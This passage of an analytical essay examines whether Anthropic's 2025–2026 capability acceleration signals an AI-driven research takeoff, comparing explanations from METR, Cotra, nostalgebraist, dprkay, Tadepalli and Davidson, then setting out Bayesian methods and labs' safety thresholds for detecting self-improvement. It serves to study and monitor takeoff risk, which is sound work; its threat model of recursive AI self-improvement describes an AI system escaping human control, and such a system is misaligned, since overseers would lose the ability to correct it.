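Her estimate is close to the twelvefold figure from the Slack polls, but the agreement is weak evidence because people judge their own speed-up so badly. Kwa estimated an uplift of only about 2.5-fold for the second quarter of 2026. If it then kept growing 3.2-fold a year, it would have reached about fourfold by October, which alone would raise the overall pace to about 1.5 times its old level. So either counting lines of code leaves out much of what AI contributes, or AI caused less of the acceleration than METR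 thinks.

Cotra is mainly concerned that the gain will compound. If each improvement in AI keeps speeding up the next, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

The AI Futures Project reached a similar view within days. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, its most bullish forecaster, had given a 50 per cent chance of a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029. Roughly, this means AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers if it could have only one or the other. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now all expect this to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They put the AI-driven pace multiplier at 1.7, five months ahead of their *AI 2027* scenario.

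The 1.7 figure is close to 2^0.8, so it combines METR's estimate of the speed-up with its guess about the cause. The result would be 1.2 if Anthropic's true speed-up is 1.3, and 2.4 if it is 3. According to 凤凰网, METR's investigation was the most important reason for the new forecast. A large revision therefore depends heavily on one company and on a number that METR itself calls a guess. The forecasters published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors, but they thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

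### A late copy of OpenAI's speed-up

The sharpest challenge to the AI explanation comes from *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread by the pseudonymous nostalgebraist, who added this argument after METR's assessment came out. The industry's frontier sped up in 2024, when reasoning models appeared, but separating the laboratories shows that the acceleration was at OpenAI, which then led the field for a while. Anthropic's models show no break until late 2025. That break is visible on the public ECI and looks much like OpenAI's, with a sudden doubling of the slope and a roughly straight line on either side.

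Each laboratory has doubled its pace once, at a different time. If AI agents had caused a second acceleration, the frontier should by now be moving four times as fast as before 2024, but it is not. nostalgebraist therefore suggests that Anthropic's acceleration may have come from large-scale reinforcement learning, a year or so later than OpenAI's.

OpenAI's scores give this some support. GPT-5 scored 150 on the public ECI in August 2025. GPT-6 Astra, released in autumn 2026, scores between 166 and 169, depending on the version of the index. That is very roughly 13 to 18 points a year, in line with the frontier's pace since 2024. OpenAI's researchers also use coding agents heavily, so if agents had doubled the pace at Anthropic, one would expect some sign of it at OpenAI too. Two models are too few to establish a trend, though, and OpenAI's newest agents may not yet have affected a released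 model.

The argument would also help explain why the speed-up shrinks to 1.4 when METR includes other developers. If METR fitted a single trend to all the models, the baseline contained OpenAI's models, which were already improving quickly before October 2025.

The reinforcement learning explanation has two problems. Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, eight months before the break, so if reinforcement learning caused the boost, it must have been through the scale of the training rather than its first use. METR also saw Anthropic's internal figures on reinforcement learning and still attributed most of the current speed-up to AI. Readers can't see METR's reasons, so how much weight they give this judgment depends on how much they trust METR. One Anthropic researcher told METR that they favoured a factor other than AI as the explanation, but Anthropic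 redacted what it was.

### One large model and a steeper line after it

METR's chart can also be read as showing a jump. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, used Claude to redraw it in several ways. In one version, Claude Mythos Preview stands well above its predecessors because it belongs to a larger class of model, and the trend after it is 1.63 times as steep as before. If researchers needed ten weeks to benefit from using Mythos internally, the ratio is 1.69. With an old slope of 15 points a year, either ratio would give a new slope of about 25 points a year, compared with METR's 29.

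The main evidence for a jump is that Claude Opus 4.7, the smaller model released just after Mythos Preview, was near the old trend line. If better methods had made Mythos Preview so strong, they should have lifted Opus 4.7 too, unless Anthropic gave it unusually little training compute. METR's statement that training compute did not grow faster seems to rule out a jump caused by model size, but dprkay suggests that the statement may refer only to the steeper slope.

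Smaller models have since improved even faster. Anthropic's models outside the Mythos class gain 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos class. The two rates can't both last, because the smaller models would soon overtake the larger ones. The smaller models may be improving faster because Anthropic trains them on output from Mythos, which lets them catch up but can't take them much further. Claude Opus 5.5 and one unreleased model are already close to the Mythos line, so this is probably only part of the explanation.

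The redrawn charts also show how little data there is. Two of the unreleased models share their dates with public ones and are probably different versions of the same models. Each differs from its public counterpart by 1.6 or 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at the new pace, so the two are hardly independent evidence.

A jump with no change of slope now looks unlikely. As Mowshowitz argued, it was a defensible reading of the public models until METR added the unreleased ones. Claude Fable 5.2, released four days after METR's assessment, is further evidence against it, since the public records from June to November rose at about 27 points a year. That estimate can't distinguish 25 points a year from 29.

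dprkay's own guess is that Anthropic's pace is now about twice the old one, but was nearer 1.5 times for much of 2026. This would remove the coincidence in METR's account, because the total speed-up would have grown along with AI's contribution. A series of straight lines, each steeper than the last, is also what the start of a takeoff would look like. But dprkay lists several other possibilities, including hiring, a bias in the index towards straight lines, and plain noise.

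### The part played by R&D compute

METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, but not in the compute that Anthropic uses for experiments. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that this is a large omission. When AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so a sensible company gives them more chips. Both the AI and the extra chips then speed up progress.

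He uses Greenblatt's formula, which gives labour a weight of 0.55 and R&D compute 0.45. If AI multiplies labour by K and the company also multiplies its R&D compute by K, AI gets 55 per cent of the credit for the extra progress. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, he applies this split to METR's 80 per cent, giving AI 44 per cent and R&D compute 36 per cent, with 20 per cent left for other causes. Staff comments in METR's assessment are consistent with this. One researcher said that they were no longer held back by code, only by ideas and compute.

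The weak point is the assumption that Anthropic increased its R&D compute in full proportion. Suppose that labour rises by a factor of K, and R&D compute ends up K^x times higher than it would otherwise have been. AI's share of their combined contribution is then

0.55 / (0.55 + 0.45x)

This gives 55 per cent if x is 1, about 71 per cent if x is 0.5, and 80 per cent if x is 0.3. Tadepalli acknowledges that chips could have been too scarce or expensive for a full response, but finds it implausible that a company which constantly debates its compute budget would have made less than a third of the best adjustment after a year.

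Spending data suggest a limit on how much extra compute Anthropic could have given to research. The fourfold yearly growth mentioned earlier comes from Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, a study for Epoch AI. If total spending stayed on that path, extra research compute had to come from other uses, such as serving customers. Anthropic's split between research and other uses isn't known, but OpenAI's was about half and half in 2025. A company that starts from half can at most double its R&D compute by shifting it from other uses. With a tenfold labour uplift, a doubling gives an x of 0.3, and AI's share of the credit is 80 per cent. With a 2.5-fold uplift, x is about 0.76 and AI's share falls to 62 per cent.

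Cotra's and Tadepalli's explanations are therefore in tension. If researchers are ten times as productive, Anthropic could hardly have found enough chips to match. But extra R&D compute also reduces the uplift needed to explain METR's finding. A fourfold uplift combined with twice the expected R&D compute would raise the overall pace to about 1.85 times its old level. Kwa's estimate also implies roughly a fourfold uplift for October, so this combination fits the code data better than a tenfold uplift.

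The disagreement is partly about whether to attribute the effect of the extra chips to AI. METR may have done so because without AI there would have been less reason to buy them. Separating the two causes still matters, because if experiments need many more chips to keep up with AI researchers, a chip shortage or a legal cap on R&D compute would slow progress considerably.

### Faster automation without a self-sustaining takeoff

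Even if AI caused most of the speed-up, a takeoff may not have begun. Davidson separates two conclusions that readers of METR's assessment tend to merge. He considers it clear that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he had expected, because AI is both better at research and improving faster than he had realised. He has changed his mind only moderately about whether progress will keep accelerating after full automation, even on fixed compute.

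He divides the feedback loop into three stages:

1. **Better models supply more research labour.** A moderate rise in the ECI brought a large rise in labour, so this stage is much stronger than he had thought.
2. **More labour increases total research effort.** Anthropic roughly doubled its pace before compute held it back, which rules out the tightest bottlenecks. A bottleneck could still appear later, and some methods may work only at larger training scales.
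3. **More research effort produces better models.** Reinforcement learning made progress easier than before, so this stage also looks somewhat stronger.

Anyone who accepts that progress has sped up must raise their estimate of at least one stage. If they doubt that AI caused the speedup, they should conclude that research effort itself produces more progress than they had believed.

Cotra's estimate falls short of the test from Cunningham and colleagues, in which self-sustaining acceleration requires research effort to rise by about 15 per cent for each ECI point. If AI had no effect on research in October 2025 and multiplied labour by ten a year later, while the AECI rose by 29 points, then labour grew by about 8 per cent per point and research effort by a little over 4 per cent at Greenblatt's weight. Even on this generous assumption, that is less than a third of the threshold. The threshold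 depends on uncertain estimates of the return to research, and would be lower if Davidson is right that the third stage has become stronger, but that stage would have to be more than three times as strong as assumed for the estimate to pass.

Anthropic may therefore have had a real, largely AI-driven acceleration that would fade if its compute stopped growing.

### What each explanation predicts for 2027

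The explanations fit the past year about equally well, but they lead to different expectations for the next one.

| Explanation | Anthropic's index over the next year | What the others do not predict |
|---|---|---|
| Compounding labour uplift (Cotra) | More than 29 points, and more in the second half than in the first | OpenAI and Google also speed up as their agents improve |
| Late boost from reinforcement learning (nostalgebraist) | About 29 points, at a constant rate | OpenAI has no second break, however much its agents improve |
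| Jump only | About 15 points | Large models improve no faster than models did before 2025 |
| Jump and steeper slope (dprkay) | About 25 points, unless model size jumps again | Smaller models slow down once they have caught up with the Mythos class |
| R&D compute (Tadepalli) | Depends on the supply of chips for experiments | Pace falls when R&D compute grows more slowly, even if agents keep improving |
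| Self-sustaining takeoff (the possibility Davidson leaves open) | Rises repeatedly | Research speeds up even on a fixed amount of compute |

*Point gains are rough extensions of the slopes given above, and most of the other predictions are inferences from each argument.*

As calculated earlier, about six months of monthly releases are enough to tell a slope of 15 points a year from one of 29. Telling 25 from 29 would take about a year, and a single large training run could confuse the result. Comparing laboratories is probably quicker. A clear break in OpenAI's or Google's trend during 2027, without a new training method to explain it, would be hard to reconcile with the view that each company gets one boost from reinforcement learning.

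The share of research that AI leads will be less helpful for telling the six explanations apart, because it could rise in the same way under all of them. Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates Anthropic's figures and expects Claude to lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and to come close to fully automating it by the end of that year.

The cost of AI labour may provide an earlier test of Cotra's view. A company's uplift from AI can keep growing only if it gets better agents or runs more of them. dprkay estimates from an OpenAI chart that the top tenth of OpenAI's researchers by AI use each used at least $7,500 of AI a day at list prices by mid-August, twice as much as five weeks before. If the real cost is a tenth of the list price, that is nearly $190,000 per researcher in a working year, and three more doublings would bring it to $1.5 million. Spending can't keep doubling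 at that rate for long, so further gains would have to come from cheaper or more capable agents.

Testing Tadepalli's explanation requires data on how laboratories use their chips. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing data on how the company allocates compute, how much of its research AI does, and how well people oversee its agents. Anthropic also plans to host outside evaluators from several organisations. Regular figures for R&D compute from before October 2025 onward would show whether it had risen faster than its earlier trend.

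In METR's next publication on the subject, a capability update of 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues evaluated public models but did not directly address the rival explanations. Such evaluations can show that AI is getting better at research tasks, but not how much of Anthropic's speed-up AI caused.

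## Combining the indicators into a judgement

Even with private data, researchers at METR and Anthropic were unsure how to weigh the evidence on Anthropic's pace, and outsiders have less to go on. A written procedure helps mainly because analysts have to decide how much each reading should count before they see it. Five steps are enough:

1. Choose a baseline period and keep it. The public ECI has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Compared with the 8.3 points a year before the 2024 break, that ordinary rate would already look like a 1.7-fold acceleration.
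2. Give each regime a probability before looking at new data. The steady trend is the null hypothesis and should start well ahead.
3. Write down how likely each possible reading is under each regime, using the predictions set out at the start.
4. Update on fixed dates, such as once a quarter, and recalculate from the original probabilities each time. Otherwise a score that Epoch AI later revises stays in the total at its old value.
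5. Log the errors. Nobody may know for years which regime held, so score forecasts of the readings instead. Epoch AI's forecast that the next ECI record would fall between 164 and 174 is a good model, because a single release could test it. If such 90 per cent intervals miss much more than one time in ten, the analyst is overconfident.

### Three earlier lists of indicators

The economist William Nordhaus asked whether ordinary economic data showed an approaching singularity, which he defined as growth above 20 per cent a year. In his model in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2021), computers and software gradually replace labour. If they substitute for it well enough, nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of capital, and growth accelerates without limit. With an elasticity of substitution of 1.25 and capital productivity rising 10 per cent a year, growth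 explodes after about 70 years. A working version of the paper applied six tests to American data up to about 2015.

| What an approaching singularity predicts | Result |
|---|---|
| Labour and capital are good substitutes (elasticity above 1) | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth is rising | Negative |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Positive, but about a century from the critical level |
| Capital grows faster and faster relative to output | Negative |
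| Computers and software are a rising share of all capital | Positive, but more than a century away |
| Hidden productivity gains appear outside the IT industry | Negative |

The list's strengths are that Nordhaus derived each prediction from a model and calculated how far the positive trends still had to go. But the tests are suited to detecting a slow replacement of labour across the whole economy. In *Failed Singularity Model* on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson pointed out that growth in Nordhaus's model accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes. A software-driven takeoff would begin with faster innovation inside a few companies, so these tests would be among the last to respond.

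Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur, chose indicators closer to AI itself. His January 2025 essay, *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, describes a slow path, in which AI has not transformed the world by 2035, and a fast path, in which AI could replace people in almost all work by about the end of 2028. On the fast path, he expected major progress on many of his indicators in 2025 and nearly all of them in 2026.

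| Sign of the fast path | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sustained progress in reasoning | Met |
| Progress on work without clear right answers | Weak: METR's researchers found none of the models' evaluation designs useful |
| Widespread use of AI agents | Met in programming |
| Tasks of several hours, with no barrier to longer ones | Met on benchmarks |
| A larger model that is better at many things, preferably by the end of 2025 | Arguably met, but late, by Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 |
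| Geometric growth in data-centre spending | Met: about 1.7-fold a year |
| One breakthrough a year on the scale of reasoning models | Unclear: no second break in the industry-wide trend |

*A selection of Newman's indicators.*

The evidence on agents is strongest for programming. In Anthropic's economic research, the share of GitHub projects with active coding agents had more than doubled since late 2025, and Claude Code users averaged 20 hours a week with it.

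These results fit the fast path better than the slow one, but they are little help in identifying a takeoff, because a steady but fast trend would also produce most of them. Newman thought the most important question was how much AI speeds up AI research, and he doubted that outsiders could see it. Even in his slow path, AI makes researchers about twice as productive, not far below Kwa's estimate of 2.5 times for Anthropic.

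Todd's check in spring 2026 came closest to addressing the question of regimes. He compared benchmarks, revenue, researchers' productivity and compute prices, and considered four explanations for Mythos Preview's high score: a fluke, an unusually large training run, general agentic skills that would keep accelerating progress, and faster research. He thought the first two most plausible. He then listed five things to watch over the next three months: Mythos Preview's time horizon, the next one or two big releases, Anthropic's revenue, better estimates of uplift, and compute prices.

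Short deadlines made this list easier to check than Newman's, but the results were mixed. Todd expected a 50% horizon of around 40 hours for Mythos Preview, and METR's tasks were too short to confirm or refute it. Claude Fable 5, the record-holder in June, was within about a point of the old ECI trend, which counted against an acceleration. Kwa and then METR did produce better uplift estimates.

Compute prices were ambiguous. Todd reasons that the rent of a chip should approach the value of the work AI can do on it. At the time, an H100 rented for about $2 an hour and could run about ten workers at GPT-5's level, so rents could rise a lot if such workers became as good as people. By August, the rent had risen to $3.38. The increase fits his argument, but a chip shortage during a steady trend would also have raised rents.

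### How much a reading should count

A likelihood ratio is the probability of a reading if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if another is true. It determines how far the odds between the two should move:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose the odds of a takeoff against a steady trend are 1 to 7. If AI has a 95 per cent chance of writing most of a laboratory's code in a takeoff and a 90 per cent chance in a steady trend, the ratio of the two probabilities is about 1.06, so learning that AI writes most of the code hardly changes the odds. If a capability index has a 60 per cent chance of steepening sharply in a takeoff and a 10 per cent chance in a steady trend, the ratio is 6, so seeing the index steepen sharply changes the odds to 6 to 7.

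The analyst multiplies the probability of each of the four hypotheses by the likelihood of the reading under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to add up to 100 per cent. The example below starts with 70 per cent for a steady trend and 10 per cent each for a plateau, a bottleneck and a takeoff. The public ECI record covers about five years and contains one clear change of pace, which suggests roughly a 20 per cent chance of a change in any year. One event is a weak basis for a rate, and AI now does far more of the research than it did in 2024, so the example raises this chance to 30 per cent.

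Four readings arrive over a year.

| Reading | Steady trend | Plateau | Bottleneck | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability index rises at least 1.5 times as fast as the baseline | 10% | 2% | 3% | 60% |
| Time horizons also lengthen faster, given the first reading | 60% | 50% | 50% | 85% |
| Chip rents rise | 30% | 10% | 70% | 60% |
| Efficiency growth at a small, fixed scale does not speed up | 80% | 95% | 90% | 25% |

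*Illustrative probabilities of each reading under each regime.*

The steady trend includes one-time jumps, because progress eventually returns to its old rate after them, so a steep year has a 10 per cent chance even without a takeoff. Under a takeoff, the chance of a steep index is only 60 per cent, because released models lag behind research.

| After | Steady trend | Plateau | Bottleneck | Takeoff |
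|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Index | 52% | 1% | 2% | 44% |
| Time horizons | 44% | 1% | 2% | 53% |
| Chip rents | 28% | under 1% | 2% | 69% |
| Small-scale efficiency | 54% | 1% | 5% | 41% |

Three readings in a row favour a takeoff, but the last one makes the steady trend the most likely regime again. The result also depends heavily on the starting probabilities. Starting with 5 per cent for a takeoff and 75 per cent for a steady trend would give a final takeoff probability of 24 per cent, while starting with 20 and 60 would give 61 per cent. Analysts who agree about every reading can therefore still disagree about the regime, so they should publish their starting probabilities to let readers see why.

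### Counting the same evidence twice

Most mistakes would happen in the second row of likelihoods. On its own, faster growth in time horizons might have a 15 per cent chance in a steady trend and a 60 per cent chance in a takeoff, a ratio of 4. But once the index has steepened, the horizons will probably steepen too, whatever the cause, because both measure the same models on similar checkable tasks. The chances then become 60 per cent in a steady trend and 85 per cent in a takeoff, so the ratio to use is only 1.4.

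An analyst who used the ratio of 4 would put the probability of a takeoff at 77 per cent instead of 53 after the second reading, and at 67 per cent instead of 41 after the fourth.

Such conditional probabilities are hard to guess for more than two or three indicators. A rougher correction replaces the number of indicators, n, with an effective number:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here r is the typical correlation between the indicators' errors. Suppose four capability measures all steepen, and each alone has a likelihood ratio of 6. If they were independent, the combined ratio would be 6^4, or 1,296, which would turn prior odds of 1 to 7 into a 99 per cent probability. With a correlation of 0.8, the four measures are worth only about 1.2 independent ones, so the combined ratio is about 8 and the probability is 54 per cent. The formula assumes that the errors are normally distributed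 and equally correlated, but even a rough estimate of r is much better than assuming it is zero.

Choosing a laboratory after seeing its results also inflates confidence. If three laboratories are on a steady trend and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of a steep year, the chance that at least one has such a year is 27 per cent. The calculation therefore needs to include both the evidence of a break at Anthropic and Google DeepMind's steady slope.

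### Pairs that separate the regimes

Some indicators that are nearly useless alone are informative in combination. For example, a halving of capability growth might have a 60 per cent chance of occurring in either a plateau or a bottleneck, so it can't distinguish between those two. Normal growth in R&D compute might have an 80 per cent chance of occurring in either a plateau or a steady trend, so it can't distinguish a plateau from a steady trend.

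If growth halves only 5 per cent of the time in a steady trend, and R&D compute grows normally in only 20 per cent of bottlenecks, the probability of seeing both signals is 48 per cent in a plateau, 12 per cent in a bottleneck and 4 per cent in a steady trend. Seeing both therefore favours a plateau by 4 to 1 over a bottleneck and by 12 to 1 over a steady trend. The main remaining alternative is a shortage of data or human judgement, since R&D compute could keep growing through it.

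| Pair | What it helps to separate |
|---|---|
| Capability slope and R&D compute growth | A plateau from a compute bottleneck; a takeoff from a burst of spending |
| Compute growth and chip rents | A shortage of chips from a loss of interest in buying them |
| AI's share of research and small-scale efficiency | A takeoff from automation that only offsets harder ideas |
| Public capability slope and release delay | Faster research from earlier releases |

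The third pair would be especially useful in 2027, when AI's share of research will probably keep rising. If efficiency at a fixed scale doesn't improve faster too, either AI's help is only making up for new ideas getting harder to find, or the gains appear only in large models.

### Setting the alarm by the cost of mistakes

A probability of takeoff does not determine what to do about it. That also depends on the cost of acting when nothing has changed, F, and the cost of failing to act when something has, M. Acting is the better choice when the probability exceeds

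F / (F + M)

The threshold is 10 per cent if a missed takeoff would be nine times as harmful as a false alarm, and 50 per cent if the two would be equally harmful.

Different responses to the same evidence should therefore have different thresholds. Asking a laboratory for more data takes little effort and makes sense at a probability of a few per cent. Halting a training run is expensive and should need a much higher probability, unless the harm from waiting is extreme. In the worked example, the analyst who treated the indicators as independent reached 67 per cent, and the one who corrected for correlation reached 41 per cent. At a threshold of 50 per cent, only the first would act. At 10 per cent, both would.

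OpenAI accepted the risk of a false alarm in a related case. In August 2026, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. The company tightened monitoring before the evidence was final, with a compute overhead of about 20 per cent (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). If the evidence had been wrong, OpenAI would have lost some compute and time. By early September, it had rated Astra as "Critical".

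### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary safety framework, contains the most precise company threshold for AI-driven acceleration. Version 3.4, in force since July, gives two ways to reach it. One is a model that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has three parts:

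- Anthropic observes or expects capability to progress at twice the normal rate. The comparison is with both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three model generations.
- It is plausible that AI's automation of research is responsible for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or compute.
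- The trend, if it continues, seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

The policy defines a doubled rate as two years' normal progress in one year. If compute and algorithmic efficiency normally each grow threefold a year, effective compute grows ninefold a year at the normal rate and 81-fold at the doubled rate. Using the earlier conversion, those rates equal about 14 and 29 ECI points a year, almost exactly the slopes that METR found at Anthropic before and after October 2025.

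METR's main estimate of the ratio is 1.9, with a wide interval, which leaves roughly an even chance that the true ratio was above two. Cotra concludes from METR's assessment that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Anthropic was more cautious, writing in its filing for a share offering in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

The policy requires only that AI's role be plausible, so doubts about the cause need not delay the alarm. It sets no standard of proof for the doubling itself. A better rule would state the required probability, for example "at least a 25 per cent chance that progress has doubled". Under that rule, the difference between 1.97 and 2 would hardly matter.

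In practice the alarm was slow. METR dates the faster pace from October 2025 and thinks models had plausibly crossed the threshold by July 2026, about nine months later. The filing came almost four months after that. The word "expects" would allow Anthropic to act sooner, based on small experiments or forecasts for a model still in training.

The threshold's wording has also changed. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified what "doubling" meant after readers had found the earlier text unclear, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists a further update. Analysts should record which version they are applying, or they could mistake a new definition for a real-world change.

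### OpenAI's and Google's thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (second version, April 2025) tracks self-improvement alongside biological and cyber risks. A critical essay, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, quotes the framework's Critical threshold for self-improvement. A model reaches this threshold if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generation's worth of improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024 and that pace lasts for several months.

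Both tests would come late. The first requires AI that already does research better than the best people. For the second, a company whose pace is now twice its old rate and doubles every year would need another 16 months to reach five times the old rate. If "several months" means four, the company would then make as much progress while waiting for confirmation as it used to make in 20 months.

The second test might not trigger in some takeoffs. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the shorter time, but a full training run takes at least about three months, so a laboratory could find better methods five times as fast and still not produce a new generation every four weeks. The essay also objects that OpenAI doesn't define a generation or explain how to compare one with another. A capability index would help, because it could express the step from o1 to o3 in points.

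OpenAI has more direct evidence. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that the company's agents produced more than three days of research output for each day its human researchers worked. If that figure is taken at face value, the three extra days would quadruple research labour. With Greenblatt's labour weight of 0.55, research would go about 2.1 times as fast, far short of the fivefold threshold. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August, so the threshold may change.

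The critical essay proposes a simpler rule of halting when METR's 50% time horizon passes two months of work. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about 40 hours, the threshold is roughly three doublings away, or about eleven months at the latest rate. The rule is easier to apply, provided METR can build tasks that long, but it measures the level of capability rather than a change of pace, so it would also trigger during a steady trend.

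The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set an alert for AI that had sped up progress substantially beyond its historical rate, without saying by how much. The steady internal index that Google reported in October 2026 would not meet this test. A rule without a number could trigger earlier than Anthropic's, for example at a speed-up of 1.5, but it also lets the company decide afterwards what counts as substantial.

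| Threshold | Evidence required | Likely timing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: dramatic acceleration | Twice the normal pace, plausibly because of AI | Months after the pace doubles, or earlier on a forecast |
| OpenAI: faster generations | Five times the 2024 pace for several months | More than a year after Anthropic's, if the pace doubles yearly |
| OpenAI: superhuman researcher | AI better at research than the best people | After AI can do most of the research |
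| Google, 2025 version | Progress substantially above historical rates | Depends on how Google reads "substantially" |

### Four figures worth publishing

All of these thresholds depend on data the companies hold. Four measurements would help outsiders most. A company could publish each as an index starting at 100, which would show the growth rate without revealing the level.

**Efficiency at a small, fixed scale.** Each quarter, the laboratory would train a small model with its current methods and report how much less compute it needed than one trained with last year's methods. In the worked example, the probability of a takeoff is 69 per cent before this reading. It falls to 41 per cent if efficiency growth has not sped up and rises to 90 per cent if it has. Another benchmark score could not change the probability as much, because the analyst already has two.

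Quarterly figures for R&D compute could be used to test Tadepalli's explanation of Anthropic's acceleration. They would also show a compute bottleneck inside a lab whose total capacity was still growing.

**The share of R&D compute that runs AI researchers.** This would show whether the feedback is approaching the level at which acceleration sustains itself.

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic had an internal model that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos and did not plan to release it. A public index can't include such a model unless the company reports its score. If companies regularly reported their internal models' scores, dated from first use, outsiders could detect a sudden doubling of the pace of progress several months sooner.

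Outside assessors could check these figures without publishing the methods behind them. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work inside the company to evaluate alignment, safeguards and monitoring. If OpenAI also let them verify quarterly figures on R&D compute and small-scale efficiency, outsiders could compare OpenAI with Anthropic and test whether the acceleration is spreading.
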